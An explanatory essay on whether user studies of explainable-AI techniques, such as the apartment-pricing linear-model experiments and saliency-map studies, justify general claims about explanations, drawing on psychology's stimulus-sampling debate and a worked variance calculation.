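# Do user studies of AI explanations generalise beyond the techniques they test?

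## What does a user study of an explanation actually test?

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Many systems, especially neural networks, produce an output through so many numerical steps that even their builders cannot follow them. Researchers have therefore developed methods for explaining these outputs. For example, when a bank's model rejects a loan application, a chart might show that the applicant's income counted against them more than their age did. Researchers usually test whether such a chart helps people by running a user study. They show participants a system's outputs with different explanations or with none, and measure what the participants understand or decide.

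A user study tests one system, one way of explaining it and one screen design on a limited set of cases, though its conclusions tend to be about "explanations" in general. Whether the result holds more widely depends on which of these factors produced it.

### The parts of a study

The *inference technique* is the method the system uses to reach its output. It may be a decision tree, a neural network, a language model or a linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The *explanation technique* is the method used to explain that output. For a simple model, there may be no separate explanation technique, because designers can show the model itself.

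*Presentation* is the form in which the explanation reaches the participant, such as a chart or a sentence, including its length, colour and layout. The explainable-AI programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, separated generating an explanation from presenting it, according to *Explanation User Interfaces*, a review of 146 papers by Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025). The *explanation interface* is everything the participant sees and can do, including the prediction and any controls.

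Four kinds of explanation are common. A feature attribution scores each input feature for its influence on the output; for an image, it is usually a saliency map, which marks the areas that mattered. A rule states conditions under which the system gives a certain output, such as refusing any loan above five times the applicant's income. An example-based explanation shows similar cases. A counterfactual describes a small change to the input that would have led to a different output ("with £3,000 more income, the bank would have approved the loan"). Feature attributions of various types are the most common in the tally by Cappuccio and colleagues, some way ahead of counterfactuals.

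The inference techniques behind these explanations have varied widely. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) surveyed experiments in which people made decisions with AI help. More of these experiments used simple models, such as linear regressions and decision trees, than deep neural networks. In some, the researchers wrote the system's outputs themselves instead of using a model. In the later review by Cappuccio and colleagues, neural networks are the most common choice, with 51 papers against 12 for models that people can read directly. The two reviews collected different sorts of paper, so the contrast may overstate the change. Still, much of the older evidence about AI explanations concerns systems quite unlike the ones that now need explaining.

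A study also needs a task, a set of cases, some participants and something to compare the explanation with. The tasks that Lai and colleagues found ranged from predicting whether defendants would reoffend to guessing the food preferences of fictional aliens. Researchers chose tasks largely because datasets were available, and often did not say how far beyond the task they expected their results to hold. Experts seldom took part, even when the task called for expertise, and it is unclear whether results from crowdworkers, whom researchers hire online by the task, would hold for judges or doctors.

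The choice of comparison can by itself determine a user study's result. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that most explanations satisfy users more than no explanation does, regardless of quality or correctness. If so, a study that compares a new technique with no explanation cannot show whether users are more satisfied because of the technique or because they got any explanation at all.

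### What researchers measure

*A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes two of the standard tests of understanding. In *forward simulation*, the participant sees an input and an explanation and predicts what the model will output, whether or not that output is right. In *counterfactual simulation*, the participant says what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Both tests are objective measures because their tasks have a correct answer.

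Other measures concern how people use the system. *Decision accuracy* is the share of decisions a person gets right with the AI's help. *Reliance* is the extent to which people follow the AI's advice, and it is appropriate when they follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. The rate of agreement is hard to interpret on its own, because an explanation that persuades people to accept all of the AI's advice will raise it.

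User studies also use self-report, in which participants rate statements such as "I understand this decision algorithm". Ratings are common and easy to collect, but they are a poor substitute for the tests above. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a review of 97 user studies, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) note that perceived and actual understanding often disagree. A result on one measure may therefore not carry over to another, even within a single experiment. Heavy use of ratings also limits comparison between studies, a complaint that *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) repeats from earlier reviews.

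### Pricing apartments with a linear model

One well-known set of experiments shows all of this at work. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people across four experiments to estimate the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear regression. (The paper appeared at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, in 2021.)

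The first experiment had 1,250 participants and a two-by-two design, plus a fifth group that had no model. Half of those with a model saw one that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other half saw one that used eight. Within each half, some participants saw the model's weights and others saw a black box. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and everyone with a model saw the same rounded predictions, so any difference between the four groups with a model had to come from how the researchers showed the model.

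The two-feature model is short enough to write out:

predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For a one-bathroom apartment of 925 square feet, the model predicts a price of $1,015,000. After ten practice apartments, participants saw twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the sale price themselves. Simulation error was the gap between their first guess and the model's prediction. The gap between their final estimate and the model's prediction measured how closely they followed the model.

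People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were better than the other groups at predicting its output. But on typical apartments, their own estimates were not significantly closer to the model's predictions than those of people who saw the eight-feature black box. This mattered because, on average, people would have made better estimates by accepting the model's prediction.

The most quoted result is that showing participants the model's weights made them worse at correcting a mistake. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced at about $1.5 million because it doesn't account for how odd that combination is. Participants who could see the weights stayed closer to this figure than participants who could not. For a less unusual, real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups departed from the model's figure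 to about the same extent.

A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave nearly the same results. The third changed the procedure. Participants now priced all twelve apartments before they met the model, which allowed the researchers to calculate the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. This measure did not differ significantly between the transparent two-feature model and the eight-feature black box either. But seeing the model's weights no longer made people worse at correcting its mistakes.

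Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that a screen full of numbers had distracted people from the strange floor plan, and that estimating the apartment's price first had made them look at it. They tested this in the fourth experiment by adding a red message that pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. People who saw the weights did worse again without the message, but the difference was no longer significant when the message was shown. The finding that transparency hides mistakes therefore held in three of the four experiments, including the fourth, but there only when nothing else on the screen drew attention to the problem. This makes it a finding about the interface and the procedure as much as about the explanation.

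### The objection from simple arithmetic

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) thought that nobody could infer that the simulation result would hold for a neural network, since predicting a linear model's output is "a matter of performing a simple multiplication". A participant who can see the weights can work out the output, at least approximately. An image classifier has millions of weights, so no one can do this, and showing the weights would explain nothing.

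The apartment experiments contain evidence for this objection. In a pilot for the third experiment, people with the clear two-feature model gave first estimates close to predictions they had not yet seen, and the researchers suspected that they had memorised the weights from earlier screens. Stronger evidence is that showing the weights helped people simulate the model when it had two features but not when it had eight, which made the sum too long to do in one's head. With eight features, participants who saw all the weights had the largest simulation errors of any group, including those who saw none.

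The objection is weaker against the finding about mistakes. Distraction by a crowded display does not depend on multiplication, so a saliency map might or might not cause it too. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues list "just one model, in one domain" among their limitations, and say that other models, users and tasks may yield different results.

Alqaraawi and colleagues later tested a more complex system. Participants studied example images that a neural network had classified correctly or incorrectly, then predicted whether it would detect a cat or a horse in a new image. Half the participants saw saliency maps with the examples. They were right 60.7% of the time, against 55.1% for the rest. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and on images that the network got wrong, participants' predictions were right less than half the time. The maps had a much larger effect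 on what participants noticed. Features that a map could highlight, such as ears and legs, made up 84% of the features participants named with maps and 55% without.

The designs of the two studies do not let us compare their results and conclude that explanations help people simulate simple models a lot and complex ones a little.

| Part | Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, first experiment | Alqaraawi and colleagues |
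|---|---|---|
| Inference technique | Linear regression | Neural network for images |
| Explanation technique | The model's own weights | Saliency maps from one algorithm |
| Presentation | Weights shown with each apartment | Maps beside the examples, none on the test image |
| Task | Guess a price on a scale | Forecast whether the network detects an animal |
| Cases | 12 apartments, two of them unusual | 14 images of cats and horses |
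| Participants | 1,250 US crowdworkers | 64 people with a technical background |
| Comparison | Weights hidden, or no model | The same examples without maps |

Every row differs, and any one of these differences, including the choice of cases, could explain a difference in results. Alqaraawi and colleagues chose images with middling network scores because participants in their pilots found low-scoring images almost unpredictable and high-scoring ones easy. Other images would presumably have produced a different percentage, even with the same network and type of map. The saliency study also used only one network and one explanation technique, as its authors acknowledge, so the objection they raised applies to their own result when somebody cites it as a verdict on saliency maps in general.

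### Three meanings of "generalise"

Alqaraawi and colleagues doubted that the apartment result, a finding about people, would hold for untested systems and techniques. Two other questions are also called generalisation, and an answer to either can be mistaken for an answer to theirs.

Researchers sometimes test whether one model's explanation holds for other models. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, took the written reasoning one language model produced before answering, removed any explicit statement of its answer, and gave the text to other models. On a set of medical calculations, the rate at which models agreed with one another rose from 25% to as much as 66%, though some of that agreement was on wrong answers. The figure describes the behaviour of language models, not people. The researchers also asked 15 computer scientists and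 healthcare researchers to rate samples of the reasoning, and the samples that produced more agreement between models got better ratings. But the study compared only four ways of generating the text, and the raters judged its clarity without using it for a task.

Users may also be unable to apply what they learned from the studied cases to new ones. Someone may learn from a saliency map that a network responds to a horse's legs, but they must still judge what the network will do when the legs appear at another angle or scale, or not at all. Alqaraawi and colleagues thought this step was especially hard. Forward simulation on new cases measures how well people do it. A good score means that these participants learned something about this model that applies beyond the examples they studied, but it doesn't show whether people would learn as much from any other technique.

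### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people at all

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguished three kinds of evaluation by how closely they reproduce a real situation, and the field still uses their scheme. *Application-grounded* evaluation tests an explanation with its intended users doing their actual work, such as doctors diagnosing patients. *Human-grounded* evaluation also uses people, but simplifies the task so that laypeople can do it and researchers can control more of what happens. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. Researchers instead compute a formal property, such as how few features an explanation mentions, as a stand-in for quality.

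Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended simplified tasks for testing general ideas about what makes an explanation good. Ideally, they wrote, the result would depend only on the quality of the explanation, whether the explanation was the model itself or was produced afterwards for a black box. The apartment experiments used simplified tasks, and their outcome changed with the number of features and the order of the questions, which suggests that this ideal is hard to reach. Evaluation on a real task gives the best evidence about that application, but a success with one hospital's doctors is specific to that setting. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought formal proxies most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the class of model concerned. They also proposed a large table of tasks against methods as one way to discover what matters across both.

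Automatic evaluation of explanations still dominates the literature, according to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), and tests with people are scarce. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a professional librarian to search the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 matched their search terms for human testing. The team read those and found that 128, or 0.7% of all the papers, had evaluated an explanation with people.

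The true share of papers that test with users is almost certainly higher. The search covered only titles and abstracts, and it used phrases such as "human experiment" or "user evaluation" but not the very common "user study". Other reviews also suggest a higher share. Rong and colleagues found 97 papers with user studies in nine conference series over five years. Cappuccio and colleagues, who included only papers with a user study, found 146 on explanation interfaces alone, more than Suh and colleagues found in the whole field. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%, but they also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five had tested with users. A fair estimate seems to be between a few per cent and a fifth, depending on which papers one counts.

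Some of the existing user tests are weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and many only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or which of two explanations they preferred when one was clearly defective. *XAI-Arena* (2026) adds that existing studies are often limited to particular methods, tasks or settings, which makes it difficult to tell how explanation quality varies across models and techniques. Most papers that introduce an explanation technique have no user evidence of their own, so any claim that the technique helps people has to rely on studies of something else.

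## Why does a result for one technique not establish one for others?

Applying a study's result to something it did not test is sometimes justified. Every user study leads to conclusions about people who did not take part, and researchers can justify these conclusions statistically. They treat the participants as a sample from a larger population, measure how much the participants differ from one another, and estimate how much the result might have changed with other people. They seldom do the same for techniques. An experiment with one type of saliency map provides no information about how much types of saliency map differ, so its margin of error accounts only for variation between participants.

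### Six words or all nouns and verbs

Psychologists who study language met this problem long before there were user studies of AI. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) illustrates it with two possible titles for an imaginary brain-imaging paper. One title reports that a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". The other reports that the region responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. The usual analysis supports only the title about the six words, though almost any researcher would prefer the one about nouns and verbs.

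In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark named this mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". An analysis treats the items in a *random* factor as a sample from a larger population, and those in a *fixed* factor as the only ones of interest. Researchers were treating their participants as random and their words as fixed, but drawing conclusions about language in general. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and analysed them with tests that allowed for variation between people or between words, but not both. In extreme cases, the tests produced false positives at least ten times as often as they should have, which is at least half the time at the usual 5% threshold.

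Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) wrote *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* to correct misconceptions about Clark's criticism, which they said had profoundly affected how researchers analysed studies of language and memory. The criticism had much less effect on brain imaging research. Westfall and colleagues judged that 63 of 100 randomly chosen imaging experiments should have treated their stimuli as a sample, and they knew of no imaging experiment that had treated both participants and stimuli this way.

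In *The generalizability crisis* (2020), Tal Yarkoni extended the argument to tasks and research sites. He pointed out that psychologists mean their conclusions to cover other tasks and sites too, but their analyses rarely treat these as random either. *Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology Across Two Crises* describes an earlier crisis in social psychology, when critics already doubted that even a repeatable result would hold if the stimuli changed slightly.

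The explanation technique belongs on Yarkoni's list. Researchers who test one technique and conclude that "explanations improve forward simulation" have analysed the technique as a fixed factor, but worded their conclusion as if they had treated it as a random factor, sampled from a wider population of techniques.

### The arithmetic

Suppose researchers want to know how much explanations raise people's scores on a forward-simulation test, compared with no explanation. Let β be the average effect of all the techniques that their claim covers. A particular technique t then has the effect

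effect of technique t = β + u_t

where u_t is the amount by which this technique is better or worse than the average. The standard deviation of u_t across techniques is τ. People's scores vary as well, and σ is the standard deviation of scores within a group.

The researchers test k techniques. Each technique has its own control group, with n people who see the explanation and n who do not. For each technique, they subtract the control group's mean score from the other group's, and they average the k differences to estimate β. The variance of this estimate is

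variance = τ²/k + 2σ²/(nk)

If individual scores have variance σ², the difference between the mean scores of two groups of n people has variance 2σ²/n. The effect also varies between techniques, with variance τ². Averaging over k separate comparisons, each testing a different technique, divides both variances by k, giving 2σ²/(nk) and τ²/k. Recruiting more people per group reduces the first term, but only testing more techniques reduces the second.

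In this example, the unit of effect is one standard deviation of people's scores (σ = 1), and τ, the standard deviation of true effects across techniques, is 0.3, an illustrative value and not an estimate. With 200 participants and one technique to test, researchers can put 100 people in each group. The standard error is then √(2/100) = 0.14 for the effect of that technique and √(0.3² + 2/100) = 0.33 for the effect of explanations in general. A paper would normally report 0.14, which is correct for the technique in the study but less than half the correct figure for a claim about explanations in general.

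Unlimited participants would reduce the standard error to zero for the single technique, but only from 0.33 to 0.30 for explanations in general.

The researchers could instead divide the same 200 people among several techniques:

| Techniques tested | People per group | Standard error for any one technique | Standard error for the average of all techniques | The same average with unlimited participants |
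|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

Testing ten techniques with ten people per group halves the standard error for the general claim without adding participants, but it provides very little information about any one technique. A developer who only wants to know whether their own technique works should test it with all 200 people.

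Often, though, a reader wants to know about a particular technique that wasn't tested, such as the one their hospital has just bought. Its effect is harder to predict than the average effect, because the new technique has its own u_t. With only a study of one technique and 200 participants, the standard error of the prediction is √(0.02 + 0.09 + 0.09) = 0.45. A study of ten techniques reduces it to 0.34, and no study of other techniques, however large, can bring it below 0.30. Unless τ turned out to be small, researchers would still have to test the new technique even if they knew the average effect of explanations exactly.

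If τ were only 0.05, the standard error for explanations in general would be 0.15 with one technique, close to the 0.14 that the paper reports. The size of the increase depends on how much techniques differ, which even a careful study of one technique can't measure.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that all groups have the same size and spread of scores, and that each person belongs to only one group. If all the techniques shared one control group and its members were unusually able, every difference would be too low, and averaging the differences would not remove the error.

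It also assumes that the techniques are a fair sample of those the claim covers, and that their effects are independent. But techniques are often related, so a long list of them can amount to a very small sample. If ten related kinds of saliency map had effects that correlated at 0.5, testing all ten would reduce τ²/k about as much as testing 1.8 unrelated techniques.

Finally, the formula holds everything else constant, including the AI system, the task and the cases. A fuller version would add a term for each of these, and each term would shrink only if researchers sampled more systems, tasks or cases. For example, the apartment experiments had thousands of participants, but their finding about mistakes rested on one or two apartments. The standard errors above are therefore too small for a claim meant to hold for other tasks.

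### More participants, more false positives

Suppose that explanations have no effect on average, so that β is 0, while τ is still 0.3. Some techniques then help people and others harm them. In a study of one technique with 200 participants, the effect is significant if the difference between the two groups exceeds about 0.28 in either direction. If the effects of techniques follow a normal distribution, 40% of such studies will find a significant effect, rather than the 5% one might expect from the significance threshold. With 2,000 participants, 77% will. Most of these results are correct about the technique in the study, but they are false positives if the paper's title presents them as results about explanations in general.

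Westfall and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated data with moderately varying stimuli and compared the usual analysis with one that treated stimuli as a random factor. With 16 participants and 64 stimuli, the second analysis reduced the standardised effect (the effect divided by its uncertainty) by 17% on average. With 64 participants and 16 stimuli, the reduction was 67%. The usual analysis therefore exaggerated the evidence most when there were many participants and few stimuli. Most user studies of explanations similarly have many participants and few techniques.

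Testing only a few techniques also makes real effects harder to detect. The *power* of a study is its chance of detecting an effect that exists, and researchers usually expect it to approach 1 as they add participants. Westfall, Judd and Kenny (2015), in *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, point out that it typically does not when the study also samples stimuli. If the average benefit across techniques is 0.2 and τ is still 0.3, a study of ten techniques with unlimited participants would detect the average benefit about 56% of the time, and a study of one technique about 10%. These figures are generous because they assume that the researchers already know τ, which they could estimate only roughly from ten techniques and not at all from one.

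Repeating a study with new people does not solve the problem either. Westfall, Judd and Kenny give the example of research on "risky shift", the supposed tendency of groups to make riskier decisions than their members would make alone. Almost all of that research used a single set of stimuli, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative. They recommend that a replication use new stimuli as well as new participants. By the same reasoning, researchers who show the same saliency maps to another 200 people can test whether the first 200 were unusual, but they would need new maps to test whether the original maps were.

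### When the effect comes from an accident of the item

A true finding about one technique may not extend to others. Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, argue that using a single stimulus also threatens *construct validity*, meaning that researchers may be wrong about what caused the effect in their own experiment. For example, if participants treat one male and one female experimenter differently, the cause could be gender, but it could also be his height or her accent. They say such a study effectively has a sample size of one, however many people take part.

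Their best evidence concerns child witnesses. Several research teams filmed a child and an adult giving the same scripted testimony, then asked people acting as jurors how credible each one was. Some teams found children less credible than adults, some found them more credible, and some found no difference. Most filmed only one witness of each age, and a few filmed two. Wells and two colleagues then filmed 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, and had seven jurors rate each witness. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult. Witnesses of the same age differed from one another far more than the age groups did, so the earlier results could have depended on which child and which adult each team filmed.

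A study like this can find a significant effect in the wrong direction, which Wells and Windschitl call *diametrical error*. In their example, adults are more credible on average, but the two groups' ratings overlap by 50%. A randomly chosen child would be rated more credible than a randomly chosen adult 10.7% of the time, or nearly 23% of the time if the overlap were 71%. Adding jurors to a study of such a pair would make the mistaken result more likely to reach significance. In the example with an average benefit of 0.2 and a τ of 0.3, about a quarter of techniques would make people worse at predicting the model. A large study of one of those techniques would find convincing evidence of harm, which could be mistaken for evidence that explanations in general do harm.

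The same thing can happen when a user study compares kinds of explanation. Suppose participants predict a loan model better after seeing a counterfactual than after seeing a feature attribution. If the study used one algorithm for each, the counterfactuals may have done better because their algorithm happened to produce short ones, or because they usually mentioned income, which everybody understands. A large difference wouldn't rule this out, since an unusually good example of one kind can easily beat an unusually bad example of another. Wells and Windschitl also reject the idea that a more complicated result is safer. If the counterfactuals helped novices but not experts, that could also be due to the particular ones they saw.

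The problem is smaller for items that every group sees. In the saliency experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues, both groups studied the same pictures, so unusual pictures could not alone have made one group perform better, though they could still limit how far the result extends. But only one algorithm produced the maps, so the experiment cannot separate that algorithm's peculiarities from the effect of saliency maps in general.

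Researchers easily overlook this problem. Wells and Windschitl emailed psychologists a description of an invented study in which a man and a woman had asked strangers for directions, and asked them to point out any flaws. When the description referred to "the male accomplice" and "the female accomplice", fewer than 15% of the academic staff mentioned that the study needed more men and women to ask for directions. When it gave the two people's names, 63% did. Papers about AI explanations could be similarly specific about what they tested. "One algorithm's maps improved people's predictions of one network" shows the limits of a result more clearly than "Explanations improved people's predictions", which sounds like a general finding.

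### Generalising across people

There is a count of how often researchers who study AI explanations overgeneralise across people, but not of how often they overgeneralise across techniques. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, examined 220 papers with user studies from 2012 to 2022. In 150 of them (68.2%), the authors drew at least one conclusion about "people", "users" or some other group without limits, or described the result as if it held in any context. The authors gave no reason for their number of participants in 194 papers (88.2%), including 127 of those 150.

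A background in computing affects how people respond to explanations, but 107 of 152 studies meant for laypeople showed no sign that the researchers had asked participants about it. In 84 of those 107, the researchers still drew unrestricted conclusions.

The 68.2% is probably a high estimate of how much researchers overclaim. One broad sentence was enough to put a paper in the unrestricted group, even if its other claims were careful. Using the present tense could also be enough, since several of the corrections that Peters and Carman suggest change little more than "prefer" to "preferred". Their evidence on whether broader claims came with larger samples is borderline. Among the 126 purely quantitative studies, they found no significant link (p = 0.061), but the link became significant when they excluded papers that had not been peer reviewed (p = 0.027).

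None of these figures measures generalisation across techniques. Peters and Carman acknowledge that they did not record which papers compared techniques or introduced new ones. One overbroad claim they quote begins "Explanations lead people to view errors as being 'less incorrect'". This generalises about both people and explanations, but their review was designed to catch only the claim about people. The two kinds of generalisation also need different remedies. Peters and Carman want researchers to justify their sample sizes, ideally by calculating in advance how many participants they need. In the formula, larger samples reduce 2σ²/(nk) but not τ²/k. Their proposal that each paper state how far its authors expect the results to hold, and why, would help with both.

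### Can researchers test a general claim instead?

The psychologist Daniël Lakens, who reviewed Yarkoni's article for the journal, thought it misdescribed what scientists do. In his view, researchers propose a general hypothesis, derive a prediction from it and try to refute the hypothesis, as the philosopher Karl Popper recommended, rather than starting with data and generalising from them. If so, a study's participants and stimuli need not be a sample of everything the hypothesis covers.

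Yarkoni (2020), in *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)*, replied that this would work only if psychologists tried to refute their hypotheses, but that they mostly confirm a prediction and count this as support. A study of explanations that reasoned this way would start from the premise that if explanations help people understand models, a particular saliency map will improve their predictions. It would then find that the map did improve them and conclude that explanations help people understand models. This is invalid, because the map might have worked for some other reason. Yarkoni compares this kind of reasoning to arguing that God loves us all because the sky should be blue if he does, and the sky is blue.

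He then tries to repair the argument by adding a premise. The argument is valid if we assume that the map could improve predictions *only* if explanations help in general, but that assumption is plainly false. It is more sensible to assume that the map would be *unlikely* to help unless explanations help in general. But researchers then need a reason to believe this weaker premise, and Yarkoni says that his argument about generalisation applies here.

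If explanations have no effect on average and the standard deviation of true effects across techniques (τ) is 0.3, about a quarter of techniques will still have a true benefit of 0.2 or more, so one success is weak evidence for the general claim that explanations help. If τ is 0.05, practically none will, and one success is strong evidence. Researchers need to know how much techniques differ, whether they describe their study as a test or as a generalisation.

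Lakens is right about claims that allow no exceptions. A single well-run experiment on one technique can refute the claim that showing people how a model works always helps them catch its mistakes, and the first apartment experiment did. But most claims about explanations are about what usually happens, and one counterexample doesn't refute those. A study of one technique is therefore much more useful for refuting a universal claim than for establishing a general one.

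### A sample of what?

Lakens and colleagues raised a different objection in *There is no generalizability crisis* (2022). They argued that Yarkoni's approach requires a defined population of all the ways to test an idea, and that nobody can define one for the abstract concepts of psychology. This is a serious difficulty for explanations too, because there is no complete list of techniques to sample from at random. Researchers test techniques that are popular, that are available as software or that they have just invented, and next year somebody may invent one that resembles none of these.

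Wells and Windschitl had already accepted that researchers can rarely define the population of stimuli or sample it randomly, but they replied that experimenters rarely choose participants at random either, and that an analysis can still treat stimuli as a random factor. Where sampling is impractical, they would accept a reasoned argument that the chosen item is typical of its kind. Somebody could perhaps make that argument for a popular saliency method, but it would make little sense for a technique that its inventors present as unlike any other.

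The objection means that nobody should take a figure such as 0.33 literally as the uncertainty about all explanations, but it doesn't justify using 0.14 instead. If the population is too vague to sample, a result from one technique is weaker evidence for a claim about it. Researchers can also narrow the claim, for example to feature-attribution methods that work on image classifiers. They could list these methods and test a selection, which they could not do for "explanations".

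Other critics think that sampling is the wrong way to reach general conclusions. Donkin and colleagues argue in *Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021) that generality comes from a theory of what the cases have in common, and that people's past behaviour is a poor guide to what they will do because they behave differently once they know more. A theory of how people use explanations might predict which techniques will work, but its predictions would have to prove correct before anyone could rely on it in place of tests.

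In *"The Generalizability Crisis" in the human sciences*, the statistician Andrew Gelman takes a position closer to Yarkoni's. He recommends treating even a lone experiment as one of many possible experiments, each with its own effect. For a study of one saliency map, the researchers would have to take τ from other studies or assume a value, which readers could at least see and dispute. Gelman also warns that a result may not hold even in the situation where researchers observed it. Three sixes in ten rolls of a die, for example, are no reason to think that the die lands on six 30% of the time. The small benefit in the saliency experiment was barely significant, so it might disappear if the same researchers tested the same maps again.

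## Across existing studies, what changes the result?

Alqaraawi and colleagues tested one kind of saliency map on one network. Other teams have tried other maps, networks, tasks and images, so comparing the results should show what a finding depends on. But two studies usually differ in several ways at once, as the apartment and saliency experiments did, so it is hard to tell which difference changed the result.

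Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, compared 68 user studies of saliency maps from 52 publications. Müller included only studies that measured how well people performed a task, not just how they rated trust or clarity. The studies also had to use real networks and real maps. Müller excluded those in which researchers drew the highlights themselves, reasoning that people find it hard to imitate what a neural network produces. This makes the review more relevant to real systems but possibly less rigorous, since researchers who simulate maps are often the ones trained in experimental methods. Müller set no minimum quality standard, and nearly half of the 68 studies reported no statistical analysis.

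Forty-seven of the studies compared saliency maps with no explanation. Of these, 26 found a benefit, 14 found a harm and 33 found no effect. The numbers add up to more than 47 because many studies had different results in different conditions. They also don't reflect effect size, so a study with a large overall benefit and a harm in one condition counts once as a benefit and once as a harm.

### The task and the AI's mistakes

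The clearest pattern in the review is in what participants had to judge. In 37 studies they judged the AI, such as by predicting its output or deciding whether it was biased. In 27 they judged the image, such as by naming the bird in a photograph with the AI's help. Only four studies included both kinds of task.

Saliency maps did best in tasks about the AI, especially finding biases. A map can show, for example, that a network recognises wolves by the snow behind them. People who saw maps were more likely to report that a network relied on an irrelevant feature, and less likely to recommend a faulty network for sale, although they did not reject it completely. But the maps did not help people understand why a network confused two classes that look alike.

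The maps rarely helped in tasks about the image. They made no difference when people classified everyday objects, and little or none when laypeople tried to tell similar birds or dogs apart. Medical experts usually did no better with them either. Two studies reported benefits for ordinary classification, but they compared people's performance with chance. In one, the possible answers had labels such as "class 1", so participants could rely only on the maps. The main exception was teaching, where people who saw maps while learning to distinguish similar categories did better in a later test.

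The effect of the AI's accuracy also depended on the task. When people had to judge the AI, maps were mostly useful when the AI was wrong, because they could reveal that it had relied on the wrong part of the image. Maps helped people judge the image itself only when the AI was right and the map drew attention to the right feature. The choice of images can also change the result. In one medical study, maps improved doctors' accuracy when a disease was present but led them to diagnose disease in healthy patients. Whether the maps appeared to help or harm accuracy overall would therefore have depended on the proportion of patients who were sick.

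These patterns are less certain than results from a controlled experiment would be, because Müller chose the factors after seeing the results and some of the categories depend on judgement. For example, Müller classed deciding whether a piece of an image matches a word as a task about the image, but classed deciding whether to accept an AI's label for an image as a task about the AI. Müller acknowledges that the two tasks have the same structure.

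### Why technique seems both important and unimportant

In 36 of the 68 studies (52.9%), people performed differently with different explanation techniques. No other factor made a difference in nearly as many studies. The AI's accuracy did in 20.6% and the type of image in 19.1%. Yet Müller concludes that factors related to the explanation technique "had surprisingly little impact".

The contradiction comes mostly from how researchers design their studies. A study can show that a factor makes a difference only if the researchers vary it. Technique varied in 54 of the 68 studies, and about two-thirds of those found a difference between techniques. Many compared several techniques, which gave them more chances to find a difference, since six techniques make 15 pairs. Hardly any study varied the kind of task, so a count of differences within studies would miss the effect of the task even if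 it were enormous.

This is a good reason not to rank the factors by these percentages, but it doesn't show that technique matters less than task. The evidence for the effect of task comes mainly from comparing studies that also differed in their networks, images and participants. Those differences could explain some of the apparent effect of task.

The answer also depends on how broadly one defines "technique". The 52.9% includes studies that compared saliency maps with quite different kinds of explanation. Among saliency maps, the choice of algorithm and the quality of the map often made no difference. For instance, people estimating someone's age from a photograph did as well with distorted maps as with normal ones. In some cases, though, the algorithm mattered. One algorithm helped people discover that a network relied on an irrelevant feature, while people using another did no better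 than chance. In an experiment with chess players, one kind of map improved their choice of moves and two others made it worse.

The differences between saliency maps and other explanations were larger. Twenty-five studies compared ordinary maps with extended versions, combinations or other kinds of explanation, such as similar examples. The ordinary maps did worse in 19 of them and better in four. Müller warns that researchers often design such comparisons to show off a new method. In about half of the 52 publications, the user study evaluated a technical innovation, so neutral comparisons would probably favour the alternative less often.

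A researcher who wants to generalise a result therefore needs to know τ, the standard deviation of effects across algorithms, for the range of explanations they have in mind. This τ may be small among saliency maps but large across all kinds of explanation. A result for one kind of saliency map could then predict results for other maps fairly well, but not for counterfactuals.

Even the small differences between maps may not hold for every task. Müller suggests that map quality often made no difference because the tasks did not depend on knowing *where* to look. Judging somebody's age requires knowing what a wrinkle implies, which even a perfect map of wrinkles doesn't show. If good and bad maps are equally useless for one task, we can infer little about how they would compare in a task where location matters.

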